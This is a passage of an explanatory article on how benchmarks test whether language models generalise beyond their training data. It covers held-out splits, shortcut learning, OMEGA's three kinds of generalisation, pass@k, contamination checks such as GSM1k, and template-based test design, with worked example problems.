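# How benchmarks test whether a trained model generalises beyond its training distribution

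## What does it mean for a model to generalise beyond its training data?

In machine learning, generalisation is a trained model's ability to give correct answers on inputs that were not among its training examples. Researchers measure it with benchmarks, which are sets of test problems with known answers that they use to score many models. For most of the field's history, the test problems closely resembled the training problems. Since language models (systems that write text by predicting it piece by piece) began to score well on Olympiad-level mathematics, researchers have focused more on the harder question of whether a model can solve problems unlike those it trained on, and how. It might extend a method it already has, combine skills it learned separately, or find a method that its training did not teach. A single accuracy figure does not show which of these the model did, so benchmark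 designers have built tests that try to distinguish them.

A model's training distribution is the range of problems, in type and difficulty, that its training examples came from. A test problem is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the same range, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it falls outside that range in some stated respect. The respect has to be stated because a problem is rarely new in every way. For a model trained to multiply numbers of up to six digits, a seven-digit multiplication is out-of-distribution in length but otherwise familiar.

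### The held-out test and its blind spot

Researchers usually test generalisation by splitting the available data at random, training the model on one part and scoring it on the other. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022) recounts that this random split was standard in language research for decades, and that the test data only had to differ from the training data.

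The held-out test does catch one serious failure, since a model that has merely stored its training examples will do badly on the rest. It also has mathematics behind it. Suppose a rule fits all N training examples without error, and b bits are enough to write the rule down. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the rule's error rate on new problems from the same distribution is at most

(b ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / N.

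A 1,000-bit rule that fits 100,000 random training examples will, with 99% probability, be wrong on no more than about 0.7% of new examples from the same distribution. This is because a bad rule is unlikely to fit so many examples by luck, and there are only so many short rules that could. The guarantee doesn't cover examples from outside that distribution. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* that two rules can both fit the training data and have comparable guarantees, yet give different answers on everything outside the training distribution.

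In their smallest example, the task is to accept a string if it consists of some zeros followed by the same number of ones. The training set is every string of up to four symbols, of which only 01 and 0011 qualify. The rule "accept 01 and 0011, reject the rest" gets all of these right and would pass any test made of equally short strings, but it wrongly rejects 000111. With so small a training set, a list of the two accepted strings can be a shorter rule than one that compares the counts, so a learner biased toward simple rules may well learn the list.

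Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, describe a network trained to sort pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network could therefore sort the pictures by at least three rules: shape, number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), or position. All three rules work on held-out pictures with the same layout, so testing on those pictures can't show which rule the network learned. When the researchers changed the positions, accuracy fell to the level of guessing, which showed that the network had been using position. They call a rule that works on pictures like the training ones but fails on others a shortcut.

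An experiment by Yang and colleagues shows how large the gap can get. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, to work out nested expressions step by step, with all arithmetic modulo 10. The training calculations were up to 595 tokens long, where a token is a word or a fragment of one. At each step, one version of the model read the whole calculation so far. A second version, with the same network design and training calculations, read only the current subproblem.

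| Length of calculation, as a multiple of the training limit | Accuracy, reading the whole calculation | Accuracy, reading only the current subproblem |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 to 1 | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| 1 to 1.25 | 79.0% | 99.3% |
| 1.25 to 1.5 | 24.5% | 99.3% |
| 1.5 to 2 | 14.2% | 99.6% |
| over 5 | 9.7% | 76.4% |

The two versions are indistinguishable within the training range, but one collapses just beyond it. Its 99.6% score within the range did not predict this failure a few hundred tokens later. The last column rules out the explanation that the collapse in the middle column happened because longer calculations were too hard for a network of this size with this training data. These figures come from a six-layer model on an artificial task, and there is no reason to expect the same curve from a large commercial model.

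Language researchers had met this problem earlier, in a messier form. Scores on GLUE, a popular suite of language-understanding tests, rose from between 60 and 70 at its release in 2018 to above 90 within a year. Hupkes and colleagues describe the many papers that followed, in which models with excellent held-out scores failed on longer sentences, other genres, or slight rewordings of the same task.

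### Which training?

A current language model goes through several rounds of training, and "beyond its training data" can refer to the data from any of them. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Many developers now follow this with a stage called mid-training, which uses narrower and cleaner data. Supervised fine-tuning then trains the model on examples of the behaviour its developers want, such as questions paired with worked answers. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model attempts problems without being given worked answers, a program checks its final answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely to recur.

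Each stage of training has its own data distribution. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, knew each distribution exactly because they built every stage themselves, with very small models (100 million parameters) and computer-generated word problems. Their pretraining problems needed 2 to 10 arithmetic operations each. They counted problems with 11 to 14 operations as just outside this distribution and problems with 15 to 20 as far outside it. In one version of the experiment, they then applied reinforcement learning to problems with 11 to 14 operations. For the resulting model, a 12-operation problem is outside the pretraining distribution but inside the reinforcement-learning one, so solving it shows generalisation beyond the pretraining data but not beyond the training data as a whole.

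Anyone claiming that a model generalises has to say where the break between training and test lies. Hupkes and colleagues classify experiments on five axes, one of which is the location of this break. It may fall, for instance, between pretraining and the final test, or between the fine-tuning data and the test.

With larger models, outside researchers usually control only the last stage of training. They start from a base model, which here means the model before the extra training whose effect they want to measure, even if it has already been fine-tuned. For *OMEGA*, a mathematics benchmark, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model that had already gone through instruction tuning. They use "out-of-distribution" to mean outside the roughly 1,000 problems in that last round. The same problem, or a very similar one, may have appeared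 in the pretraining data, which is largely undisclosed.

### Three kinds of generalisation

A test problem can depart from the training distribution without changing the method needed to solve it. Zhang and colleagues, for example, move the same arithmetic from a story about zoo animals to one about teachers in schools. Sun and colleagues distinguish three kinds of departure that do place demands on the method.

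**Exploratory generalisation** is the application of a learned method to harder problems of the same type. In an example from the OMEGA benchmark, a model is trained to count the rectangles whose sides all lie along the sides or diagonals of a regular octagon, then tested on a regular dodecagon (12 sides). The same procedure works for both. It takes two perpendicular directions, lists the sides and diagonals that run in each, and counts the ways to choose two lines from each list so that all four corners land within the polygon. It then repeats this for the other pairs of directions. The octagon has four pairs of directions and 40 rectangles; the dodecagon has six pairs and 315, so the model needs no new method but must carry out more steps without error. In the blog post *OMEGA*, which introduces the benchmark, Dziri (2025) gives the simpler example of a model that reliably multiplies six-digit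 numbers but fails at seven digits, although the algorithm is the same.

**Compositional generalisation** is the solving of a problem that needs two or more skills which the model practised only separately. Here the model practises finding the greatest common divisor (GCD) of two integers, such as 21385 and 2961, whose GCD is 329. It also practises finding the real roots of polynomials such as −36x³ + 272x² − 412x − 240, which are 5, 3 and −4/9. The test then asks for the GCD of two polynomials, x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and x⁴ − 3x² − 4. Factoring gives

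x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 = (x² + 1)(x³ − 1)

x⁴ − 3x² − 4 = (x² + 1)(x² − 4)

and the answer is x² + 1. Running the two practised routines one after the other will not get there. The only real root of the first polynomial is 1, and those of the second are 2 and −2, so a solver who listed real roots and looked for a match would conclude that the polynomials share nothing. The solver has to carry the idea of a largest shared factor over from integers and apply it to the factors themselves. Sun and colleagues intend this: they want test problems that integrate two skills, as opposed to chaining them.

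**Transformative generalisation** means solving a problem with a different method when the learned method fails or becomes impractical. The training problem is to count the distinct five-letter words that can be formed from three c's, two a's and two t's, where any string of letters counts as a word. Splitting the count into cases by the number of c's works well. Every word has at least one c, because only four other letters are available. There are 40 words with three c's, 60 with two and 30 with one, for a total of 130.

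The test problem is to count the words of length n that can be made from n − 1 copies of each of three letters. Going case by case now means listing every permitted combination of letter counts. There are 18 of these for n = 5 and 228 for n = 20, and no fixed list works when n is left as a variable. It is quicker to ignore the limit at first and count all 3ⁿ words, since each position has three choices. Only three of these words break the limit, those that repeat a single letter n times, so the answer is 3ⁿ − 3, which is 240 for n = 5.

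### Where the typology comes from

Sun and colleagues adapted these kinds from the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, who divided creativity into combinational, exploratory and transformational in *Creativity and artificial intelligence* (1998). Combinational creativity puts familiar ideas together in unfamiliar ways, as in William Harvey's description of the heart as a pump, which Boden mentions in *Computer Models of Creativity* (2009). Exploratory creativity works within an accepted style of thinking, such as a school of painting or a theory of molecules, and finds out what its rules allow. Transformational creativity changes one of the rules. To arrive at the structure of benzene, Friedrich von Kekulé had to abandon the assumption that organic molecules were open strings of carbon atoms and allow a closed ring. *Universe of Thoughts* (2025) restates the scheme in computational terms,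 in which combination changes the source of the material, exploration keeps the current rules, and transformation alters them.

Boden used these labels to classify the ways new ideas arise in a mind, but benchmarks use them to classify problems by their relation to a training set, before any model has attempted them. A problem's category therefore depends on what the model was trained on. The dodecagon problem is exploratory for a model trained on octagons, but another part of OMEGA uses the same question as a compositional test for a model that has practised rotating polygons and counting patterns in random words. For a model already trained on dodecagons, it would be in-distribution. Boden allowed for something similar when she distinguished ideas that are new to one mind from ideas that are new in history, and considered the first notion more basic.

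The standard for the third kind is also lower. Kekulé's ring opened up a field of chemistry. A model that solves the word problem by counting everything and subtracting the excess has switched to a textbook technique that its latest training did not teach, which is much less than inventing a method. Sun and colleagues also treat transformative problems as the hardest of the three, whereas Boden thought combinational creativity was the hardest for a computer to model, because apt combinations draw on so much knowledge of the world.

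Boden conceded that the distinction the benchmark borrows, between exploration and transformation, has no clear boundary. Any change of rule, however trivial, makes something new possible, so someone has to judge whether the change is superficial. The benchmark requires a similar judgement about when a familiar method has become impractical. At n = 5, for example, a patient solver could still work through the 18 cases.

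Authors also use these terms differently. *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* (2025) treats *combinational* and *compositional* abilities as largely overlapping but not identical. *Exploratory* is more likely to mislead, because in *CreativeBench* (2026) it covers problems that require departing from the dominant solution patterns, which is closer to what Sun and colleagues call transformative. A low "exploratory" score on one of these benchmarks is therefore not evidence for or against an "exploratory" score on the other.

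### Counting attempts: pass@k

Scores on all such tests depend on how many tries the model gets. A language model usually picks its words with some randomness, so it can fail a problem on one attempt and solve it on the next. The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers to a problem is correct. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) reports that Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI, solved 28.8% of 164 programming problems with one sample each and 70.2% with a hundred samples each.

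Drawing exactly k answers and checking whether any is right gives a noisy estimate. Chen and colleagues instead draw a larger number n of answers per problem (200 in their case, for k up to 100), count the number c that are correct, and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k answers that contain no correct one. The benchmark score is the average of this quantity over the problems.

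If n = 10 samples include c = 1 correct answer and k = 5, there are C(10, 5) = 252 ways to choose five of the ten answers, and C(9, 5) = 126 of them miss the correct one. So pass@5 is 1 − 126/252 = 0.5, as expected when half of the answers are chosen. Using the observed success rate of 0.1 to compute 1 − (1 − 0.1)⁵ gives a biased estimate, about 0.41 here, which is too low when averaged over many repetitions.

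Chen and colleagues also describe pass@k as the result of letting an oracle that can check the answers pick the best of k. A user without such a checker does not get that benefit, so pass@1 is the better guide to how reliable a model is in use. Pass@k with a large k shows whether the model can produce a correct answer at all. Suppose a base model solves a problem once in 200 attempts. Its pass@1 is 0.005, but its pass@128 is about 0.47. If further training raises pass@1 on that problem to 0.5, the model has become far more reliable at solving a problem it could already solve on rare occasions.

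## How can testers know that a problem is new to a model?

If a model is trained on octagon problems and then solves OMEGA's dodecagon problem, it may have extended the octagon method, or its pretraining data, which Sun, Hu and colleagues did not control, may have included dodecagon problems. The same doubt applies to any model whose pretraining data is undisclosed.

The worst case is contamination, where test problems or close copies of them appear in a model's training data. Developers try to prevent it by deleting training text that shares long runs of words with known benchmark questions, or that scores too high on a measure of similarity to them (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024, *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*). Filters that look for shared wording can miss a problem that someone has paraphrased or discussed on a forum.

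When testers don't know what a model was pretrained on, a claim that it generalises is harder to trust than a claim that it fails to. Contamination, where test problems appear in the training data, can let a model answer correctly without generalising, but it seldom causes a wrong answer. Testers who credit a model with generalising therefore have to show that the problem was new, and they can be certain of that only if they control all of the model's training data.

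### Training a model from scratch

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, trained models of 62,000 to 3 billion parameters only on strings of letters and two operations. F1 replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, wrapping round from Z to A. F2 moves the first letter of the string to the end. Each training example consists of a string, two operations, the intermediate string and the answer. For example, F1 turns APPL into NCCY, and F2 then turns NCCY into CCYN. The intermediate string serves as a very short reasoning trace, the step-by-step text that a model writes before its final answer. An attempt counted as correct only if both the trace and the answer matched exactly.

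The researchers then used different pairs of operations in training and test. They also fine-tuned two much larger pretrained models, Meta's LLaMA3-8B and Alibaba's Qwen3-14B-Instruct, on the same kind of data.

| Pair of operations in the test | Trained from scratch | LLaMA3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same as in training | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| New pair, both operations known | 0.01% | 8.52% | 0.01% |
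| One operation never seen | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Neither operation seen | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The result for new pairs of known operations is the most informative. In one version, the training pairs were F1–F2, F2–F1 and F2–F2, and the test pair was F1–F1, so the model had seen both operations in both positions. It wrote the correct intermediate string every time but the wrong final answer almost every time. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the model copying the most similar pattern from training, F1 followed by F2. For APPL, that gives CCYN instead of the correct answer, APPL. They trace the few correct answers to strings such as ANAN, on which F1 and F2 have the same effect. Only 26 of the 456,976 possible four-letter strings are like this, about 0.006%, which fits the reported score.

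A model trained only on F1–F2 and tested on F2–F1 got every answer right but every trace wrong. These two operations give the same result in either order, so the model could write out the steps in the familiar order and still reach the correct string. When the researchers replaced F1 with an operation that reverses the string, which made the order matter, answer accuracy also fell to 0%.

The zero scores on unseen operations are much weaker evidence about reasoning. Training examples that contain only F1 don't show what the symbol F2 stands for, so a person given the same examples would fail too. The same is true of another test, in which the strings contained letters that never appeared in training.

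The models also failed on changes of length, which were a fairer test. After training on four-letter strings, they scored 0% on strings of two, three, five or six letters, and tended to add or drop letters to match the training length. To test changes of format, the researchers inserted, deleted or replaced symbols in the question. LLaMA3-8B's score fell from 100% to 32.3% at a noise level of 5%, and to 1.1% at 30%. Deleting a letter also shortens the string, so the change in length may explain some of this drop.

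Zhao and colleagues conclude that the difference between the training and test distributions governs whether step-by-step reasoning works. They support this with a theorem. With probability at least 1 − δ,

test error ≤ training error + 2BΔ + B√(ln(1/δ) / 2n),

where n is the number of training examples and B is the largest error that a single problem can contribute. Δ is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one set of problems, and it runs from 0 to 1. The theorem can't explain the collapses, however. If no test problem could have occurred in training, as with a new pair of operations or a new string length, then Δ is 1 and the right-hand side is at least 2B. The error can never exceed B anyway, so the bound is compatible with any result, including a perfect score.

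The tiny models in such experiments may not represent large ones. Zhao and colleagues partly address this, since the pattern barely changed between 62,000 and 3 billion parameters, and the two larger pretrained models also failed. But the training data were tiny too, and testing larger models does not solve that problem. After fine-tuning on chains of two operations, both pretrained models scored 0% on chains of one. A 14-billion-parameter model can presumably move one letter to the end of a string. The fine-tuning probably taught it a rigid two-step template, because nothing in the data rewarded anything more flexible. The models trained from scratch did better on new lengths when Zhao and colleagues grouped the training text so that it covered a range of lengths. Small models do not always fail in this way either. Yang and colleagues' arithmetic transformer handled much longer calculations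 when it read only the current subproblem.

Testers can be sure what a model has seen only if they train it from scratch, but the results then come from a model trained on much narrower data than any developer would use for a large model. To learn about models with ordinary pretraining, testers have to find a problem that the pretraining text is unlikely to contain.

### Inventing a puzzle

Testers can make up a language or a game. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, did this for part of DELTA, a benchmark of programming problems. They adapted Manufactoria, a 2010 Flash game in which players build factories that sort robots. Each robot carries a tape, a string of coloured symbols such as BRR (blue, red, red). A "puller" removes the symbol at the front of the tape and sends the robot down a path that depends on the symbol's colour, and a "painter" adds a symbol at the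 back. In DELTA, the model must write the factory as a program in a text language that the prompt explains. The 14 families of problems range from accepting tapes that start with BR to adding 8 to a binary number.

In one family of problems, the model must design a factory that accepts any tape containing a given sequence. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an open model with 4 billion parameters, solved none of the 100 test problems in this family with 128 attempts at each, though it mastered them after reinforcement learning. Its initial failure doesn't show that the problems were new to it, since a model can also fail at familiar problems. Sun, Cao and colleagues offer three arguments that they were new.

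They argue first that solutions to the original game survive only as images on old websites, and that their text language did not exist before. The claim about images is wrong. *Manufactoria solutions*, by Nayuki, provides saved games for 31 levels and written explanations of the algorithm for most of the harder ones. In *Manufactorium*, a thread on the Straight Dope message board, a player posted a complete solution as a line of text and described the method in words. The claim about the language is stronger. The old text codes list grid squares and the parts on them, which looks nothing like DELTA's programs of named nodes and branches.

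They also argue that they wrote new problem families and reused none of the game's levels. The individual problems do seem new, but several families closely resemble levels in the game. One level that Nayuki explains requires strings that end in blue, and a DELTA family requires tapes that end in a given sequence such as BB. Another level accepts binary numbers of at least 16, and a DELTA family uses thresholds such as 13. The game also has a level on adding 1 to a binary number, while DELTA adds 8.

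The third and weakest argument is that the puzzles need strategies unlike those of conventional programming or of problems about Turing machines (the standard mathematical model of a computer). Sun, Cao and colleagues themselves compare the game's logic to building finite-state automata, textbook devices that move between a fixed set of states as they read symbols one at a time. Wang (2021) proves in *Computing Power of the Game Manufactoria* that factories and Turing machines can simulate each other, and remarks on their "close affinity".

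The best evidence against the last argument is a failed attempt by the untrained model, printed in DELTA's appendix. The task was to accept tapes that contain BRRR. The model immediately proposed simulating a finite-state machine whose states record how much of BRRR has appeared so far, which is the right method. But its transitions were wrong. If the tape began with R, or if a second B followed the first, the program rejected the tape instead of continuing to look. It therefore accepted tapes that *start* with BRRR but wrongly rejected RBRRR. The appendix also prints a successful attempt from after training, which used the same kind of machine with the transitions corrected.

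Manufactoria therefore has new notation and new problems but requires a familiar kind of reasoning. It is a good test of whether training can teach a model to carry out a procedure it previously could not, but a weaker test of whether a model can devise a method it has never encountered.

### Hidden and newly written questions

Inventing a game takes a lot of work, so most benchmark makers instead keep their questions secret or write them after the models have finished training. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), researchers at Google, do some of both in *Humanity's First Exam*. They wrote 544 questions that are easy for people, published 112 and kept the other 432 private. They finished writing in late July 2026, and 16 of the 18 models in their main comparison were released after that. Those release dates don't show when training ended, so the private questions rely mainly on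 secrecy.

A hidden test is hard to keep completely secret, because testers can only examine a commercial model by sending the questions to the company that runs it. Zhang, Da and colleagues, who wrote the hidden test GSM1k, believed that companies do not usually train on such queries. In case they were wrong, they held back a few finished problems and never included them in the test. Kelly and colleagues had also shown draft questions to earlier models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, to keep only those that at least one of the models got wrong.

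Even perfect secrecy ensures only that a model has not seen a test's particular questions, not that the type of question is new to it. In one GSM1k problem, Lee bought 6 shares at $40 each and wants to know what price per share would bring a profit of $24. Nobody had published that problem, but schoolbooks are full of similar ones, and any large model has presumably read many of them. A hidden test of this kind is therefore an ordinary held-out test that is better protected against leaks. Models may also learn a hidden test's format from its public examples, and there are signs that this has happened with ARC-AGI, a well-known series of grid puzzles.

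### Comparing known problems with close copies

A hidden test set is more useful alongside a public one of the same kind, because a model that has memorised the public questions should do worse on the hidden ones. Zhang, Da and colleagues built GSM1k in 2024 for comparison with GSM8k, a public set of school arithmetic problems that OpenAI released in 2021. Developers often reported their models' scores on GSM8k.

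The comparison only works if the two sets are equally hard. Human annotators wrote 2,108 candidate problems to match GSM8k in the number of solution steps, and the researchers kept 1,205 after checking the answers and matching their size to GSM8k's. People who tried to pick out the one GSM1k problem among five succeeded 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, annotators solved an average of 4.07 GSM8k problems and 4.36 GSM1k problems. Two language models that predate GSM8k's publication, and so could not have memorised it, did about equally well on both sets.

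The worst models in the study scored about 8% lower on GSM1k than on GSM8k. The Phi and Mistral families lost accuracy at almost every size, while the leading models of the time, including GPT-4, Claude and Gemini, lost little or none. Models that assigned a higher probability to GSM8k's text tended to have larger drops, which suggests partial memorisation, although the correlation was moderate (a squared rank correlation of 0.36).

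However, these models could do more than recite answers. Phi-2, a small model from Microsoft, scored 6% lower on the new problems but still solved over half of them. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose score did not drop. Zhang, Da and colleagues doubt that Mistral kept test problems away from its largest model alone. They think it more likely that a strong enough model learns to solve such problems even if it has also seen the test.

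It takes less work to turn known problems into templates that generate many versions of each problem with different values. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) wrote 100 templates from GSM8k problems and generated 50 versions from each. Accuracy declined when only the numbers changed. It fell much further, by up to 65%, when the researchers added a clause that sounded relevant but had no bearing on the answer. The models they tested are now several generations old.

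Renumbering is quick, but the new versions all stay close to the original, so they cover only a small part of the possible problems, as Zhang, Da and colleagues point out. New numbers can also make a problem harder. Hong, Wu and colleagues' *Benchmarking LLMs' Mathematical Reasoning with Unseen Random Variables Questions* renumbers problems from MATH, a public set of competition questions. In one original problem, a right triangle has shorter sides of 10 and 24, so its longest side is 26. With the random sides 16 and 10, the longest side is √356, about 18.87. A model that does worse on the second version may have memorised the first, or it may have made a mistake in the harder arithmetic. Hong and colleagues adjusted the difficulty by hand and report no significant increase in calculation errors, which makes memorisation more plausible but doesn't prove it.

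OpenAI's o3-mini, a model from early 2025, solved 97.4% of the original MATH problems and 92.5% of the renumbered ones. It solved all five versions of 82.6% of the problems. If its errors had fallen at random, that figure would have been about 68% (0.925 to the fifth power). The errors were therefore concentrated in certain problems, as one would expect if the model could apply most of the methods reliably but not all of them.

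### Reliability on easy questions

Current models can solve problems much harder than school arithmetic, but they still make mistakes on close variants of a problem. Humanity's First Exam has 136 families of four questions, each with an original and three variants. A variant may rename the objects, reorder the clauses or change the layout of a picture, and its answer may differ, but it is meant to require the same skill and logic and to be equally difficult. More than half of the questions include an image. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

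Kelly and colleagues asked each model each question six times, without tools. Their main score differs from pass@k in that it requires all k answers to be correct, not just one. If c of n answers to a question are correct, the chance that k answers drawn at random from the n are all correct is C(c, k) / C(n, k). They set k to 4 and multiply the results for the four questions in a family, which gives the chance that all 16 drawn answers are correct. A single mistake can lower this score sharply. A model that gets 23 of its 24 answers in a family right has a single-try accuracy of 96%, but its family score is only a third, because the question with the mistake scores C(5, 4) / C(6, 4) = 5/15.

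The five best models got 96% to 98% of questions right on a single try. Their family scores averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, in ninth place, got 93.4% of questions right on a single try and had a family score of 73.7%. All of these models solved at least one question in every family.

Most of these failures do not look like a missing skill, because a model that lacked the skill behind a family would tend to fail several of its four questions. Gemini 4 Carbon's family score was 80.5%, only slightly above the 77.4% it would have scored if its failures on the four questions had been independent. Among the 12 best models, most families with any failure had just one troublesome question, whereas o3-mini's errors on renumbered mathematics were clustered. About three-quarters of the wrong answers in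 these families came from misreading an image.

But different models often failed the same question. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, and models gave 78 wrong answers to it, compared with 11 to the other three questions combined. That variant was evidently harder for models than the other questions. It may have been harder for people too, but Kelly and colleagues tested people only on the original questions. They also selected questions that earlier models had got wrong, so the scores can't be read as error rates in everyday use.

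Close variants of a problem measure different things depending on whether the original was already public. If it was, as with GSM8k, a lower score on the variants is a sign of memorisation. If the original is as new as its variants, a model can't have memorised it, so the variants measure reliability. In Humanity's First Exam, the 12 best models did about equally well on originals and variants, as expected if neither had leaked. Familiarity with a problem rarely makes a model fail, but it did in about 8% of wrong answers, where a model accepted a false premise or gave the textbook solution to a famous puzzle whose key condition had been changed.

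Variants of this kind deliberately keep the method and the difficulty the same, so they cannot show whether a model generalises in any of the three ways that OMEGA distinguishes. For example, 130 five-letter words can be made from three c's, two a's and two t's. Changing the supply to four c's, two a's and one t changes the answer to 70, so a model that has memorised 130 will get it wrong, but the same division into cases still works. Asking for eight-letter words from a larger supply would make the same method longer and so test exploratory generalisation. GSM-Symbolic does something similar by adding one or two clauses to a problem, each of which requires more steps. Only a change that makes the division into cases impractical would test whether the model can find another method.

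## How is a test suite built to separate the three kinds of generalisation?

To separate the three kinds of generalisation, test suite builders must control how each test problem differs from the training problems. The difference should make the learned method longer, require a second learned method, or make the learned method useless, and ideally it should do only one of these. Large collections of existing problems don't allow this control. As Dziri points out, they mix topics and difficulty levels, so it is hard to tell which skill a model has learned from them. Sun, Hu and colleagues instead wrote programs to generate the problems for the OMEGA benchmark.

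### Templates and complexity levels

A problem template is a program that generates problems of one type, with adjustable parameters and computed answers. Sun, Hu and colleagues wrote 40 of them (41 according to their appendix) in six areas: arithmetic, algebra, combinatorics, number theory, geometry, and logic and puzzles. One template produces questions about paths through a grid, and its parameters are the size of the grid and the list of blocked cells.

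Each template was meant to need a single method, so that training on it would teach something identifiable. Changing a template's parameters was also meant to change how the solution proceeds, since changing only the numbers in a problem often doesn't.

How a template computes its answers depends on the type of problem. For counting problems, it checks every case. To find where two curves cross, it searches over many closely spaced points. For questions about overlapping polygons, it counts the regions with image-processing software. Sun, Hu and colleagues treat all these answers as correct by construction. That assumption is safest for the exhaustive counts, since a search over points can miss two crossings that are very close together, and image software can miss a tiny region.

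Each template also has a complexity measure, which sorts its problems into levels.

| Template | What the measure counts | Levels 1 and 2 | Level 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rank of a matrix | Rows | 3 and 4 | 6 |
| Roots of a polynomial | Highest power | 3 and 4 | 5 |
| Greatest common divisor | Digits | 4–7 and 10–12 | 15–20 |
| Circle constructions | Statements | 10 and 15 | 20 |
| Who-lives-where logic puzzles | People or attributes, whichever is more | 2 and 3 | 4 |
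| Paths in a grid with blocked cells | Grid size | 5–10 and 10–20 | 20–30 |

The levels rank problems only within a template. Finding the rank of a matrix with six rows takes more than three times as much arithmetic as finding the rank of one with four, because the work grows roughly with the cube of the number of rows. A step from level 2 to level 3 in another template may add much less work, so the same drop in accuracy can mean different things in different templates.

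Even within a template, the complexity measure can miss what makes a problem hard. One of OMEGA's sample questions uses a 4×4 grid with cells (0,1), (2,1), (3,1) and (2,3) blocked, which leaves only one path through. An open 4×4 grid has 20 paths but the same complexity level.

### Splitting by complexity

For exploratory generalisation, the split is a simple cut. Let τ be a template, θ a choice of its parameters, and x(τ, θ) the resulting problem. The complexity measure δ assigns a positive whole number δ(θ) to each choice of parameters. The researchers pick a threshold δ₀ and divide the template's problems as follows:

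training and ID test: problems x(τ, θ) with δ(θ) ≤ δ₀

OOD test: problems x(τ, θ) with δ(θ) > δ₀

In their main experiments, Sun, Hu and colleagues set δ₀ to 2. They trained on 1,000 problems from levels 1 and 2, and tested on another 100 from those levels and 100 from level 3.

Interpreting a model's OOD score requires its ID score. If a model fails both tests, it has not learned the method reliably, so its failure on harder problems is weak evidence about how well it generalises. If it does well on the ID test but badly on the OOD test, it has learned something that works only at low complexity.

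The threshold also has to suit the base model. Sun, Hu and colleagues chose levels at which the base model solved fewer than half of the training problems, to leave room for improvement. The model still had to solve some, because reinforcement learning needs successes to learn from. A suite calibrated for one model may therefore be too easy for a stronger one, in which case its builders would have to raise the threshold and generate new sets.

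### Requiring two skills

OMEGA has seven compositional settings, each of which pairs two templates. The model trains on 500 problems from each template. Sun, Hu and colleagues set three rules for these sets:

- The test problem must integrate the skills, not just chain them.
- Each skill that the test problem needs must appear separately in training. Otherwise a model could fail because it lacks a skill, even if it is good at combining the ones it has.
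- The training problems must be hard enough that the model learns something from them, since otherwise there would be no new skills to combine.

One setting follows these rules well. In the first training task, black and white chips lie on a 5×5 grid, all chips in the same row or column have the same colour, and no chip can be added without breaking this rule. Given the colours of a few chips, the model has to work out how many chips there are. In the second training task, the model finds the probability that letters stay in place when a word is shuffled, which gives it practice in counting cases under a constraint. The test question is how many arrangements of chips are possible.

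To answer it, the solver can give each row and each column a colour and put a chip of that colour wherever a row and column have the same colour. There are 2⁵ − 2 = 30 ways to colour the rows using both colours, and 30 ways to do the same for the columns, which gives 30 × 30 = 900 arrangements. Adding the all-black and all-white grids brings the total to 902. The solver needs the first skill to see that rows and columns have colours, and the second to count the possibilities without missing any.

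Another setting, which pairs distances in circle constructions with counting the points where two graphs cross, is much weaker. In the test problem, a circle of radius 4 has its centre at (t, t²) and moves from t = 0, and the model must find when the circle is first tangent to the x-axis. This happens when the centre is 4 units above the axis, so t² = 4 and t = 2. The problem is easier than many of the training problems, and a model could solve it without having improved at either skill.

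The chip question and the dodecagon question both appeared in the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a public competition held months before the release of Qwen2.5, OMEGA's base model. Either question may therefore have been in the model's training data.

The compositional and transformative test sets are also small, with 20 to 50 problems per setting. If a model's true accuracy is 50%, its score on 20 problems has a standard error of about 11 percentage points, so gains of a few points on a single setting could easily be due to chance. These problems have no complexity levels, so when a model fails one, the cause may be the combination of skills or the amount of work.

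### Making the learned method fail

In a transformative set, the test problem must come from the same template family as the training problems, so that it looks familiar, but the method learned in training must fail on it. The training problems must again be hard enough for the model to learn that method properly.

OMEGA's polynomial setting meets these rules. The training problems have fractions or whole numbers among their roots, so a solver can list the candidates, test them and factor. The test problem is to solve

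x⁵ + 10x³ + 20x − 4 = 0.

Any rational root of this equation would have to be ±1, ±2 or ±4, and none of these works, so more time spent on the old method would not have helped. The intended solution substitutes x = t − 2/t. Most of the terms cancel, leaving t⁵ − 32/t⁵ = 4. This is a quadratic equation in t⁵ with solutions 8 and −4, and either one gives x = 2^(3/5) − 2^(2/5), about 0.196.

The matrix setting does not follow the rules. In training, the model finds the rank of a matrix by Gaussian elimination, which means subtracting multiples of rows from one another and counting the rows that don't become zero. The test matrix has a 1 wherever the row number plus the column number is even, and a 0 everywhere else. Sun, Hu and colleagues intend the solver to write it as a sum of two simpler matrices. But its odd-numbered rows are all identical, and so are its even-numbered rows, so elimination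 quickly reduces all but two rows to zero and gives the correct rank of 2. A model can solve this problem with the method it practised, so a correct answer is not evidence that it switched methods.

### Programs as answers

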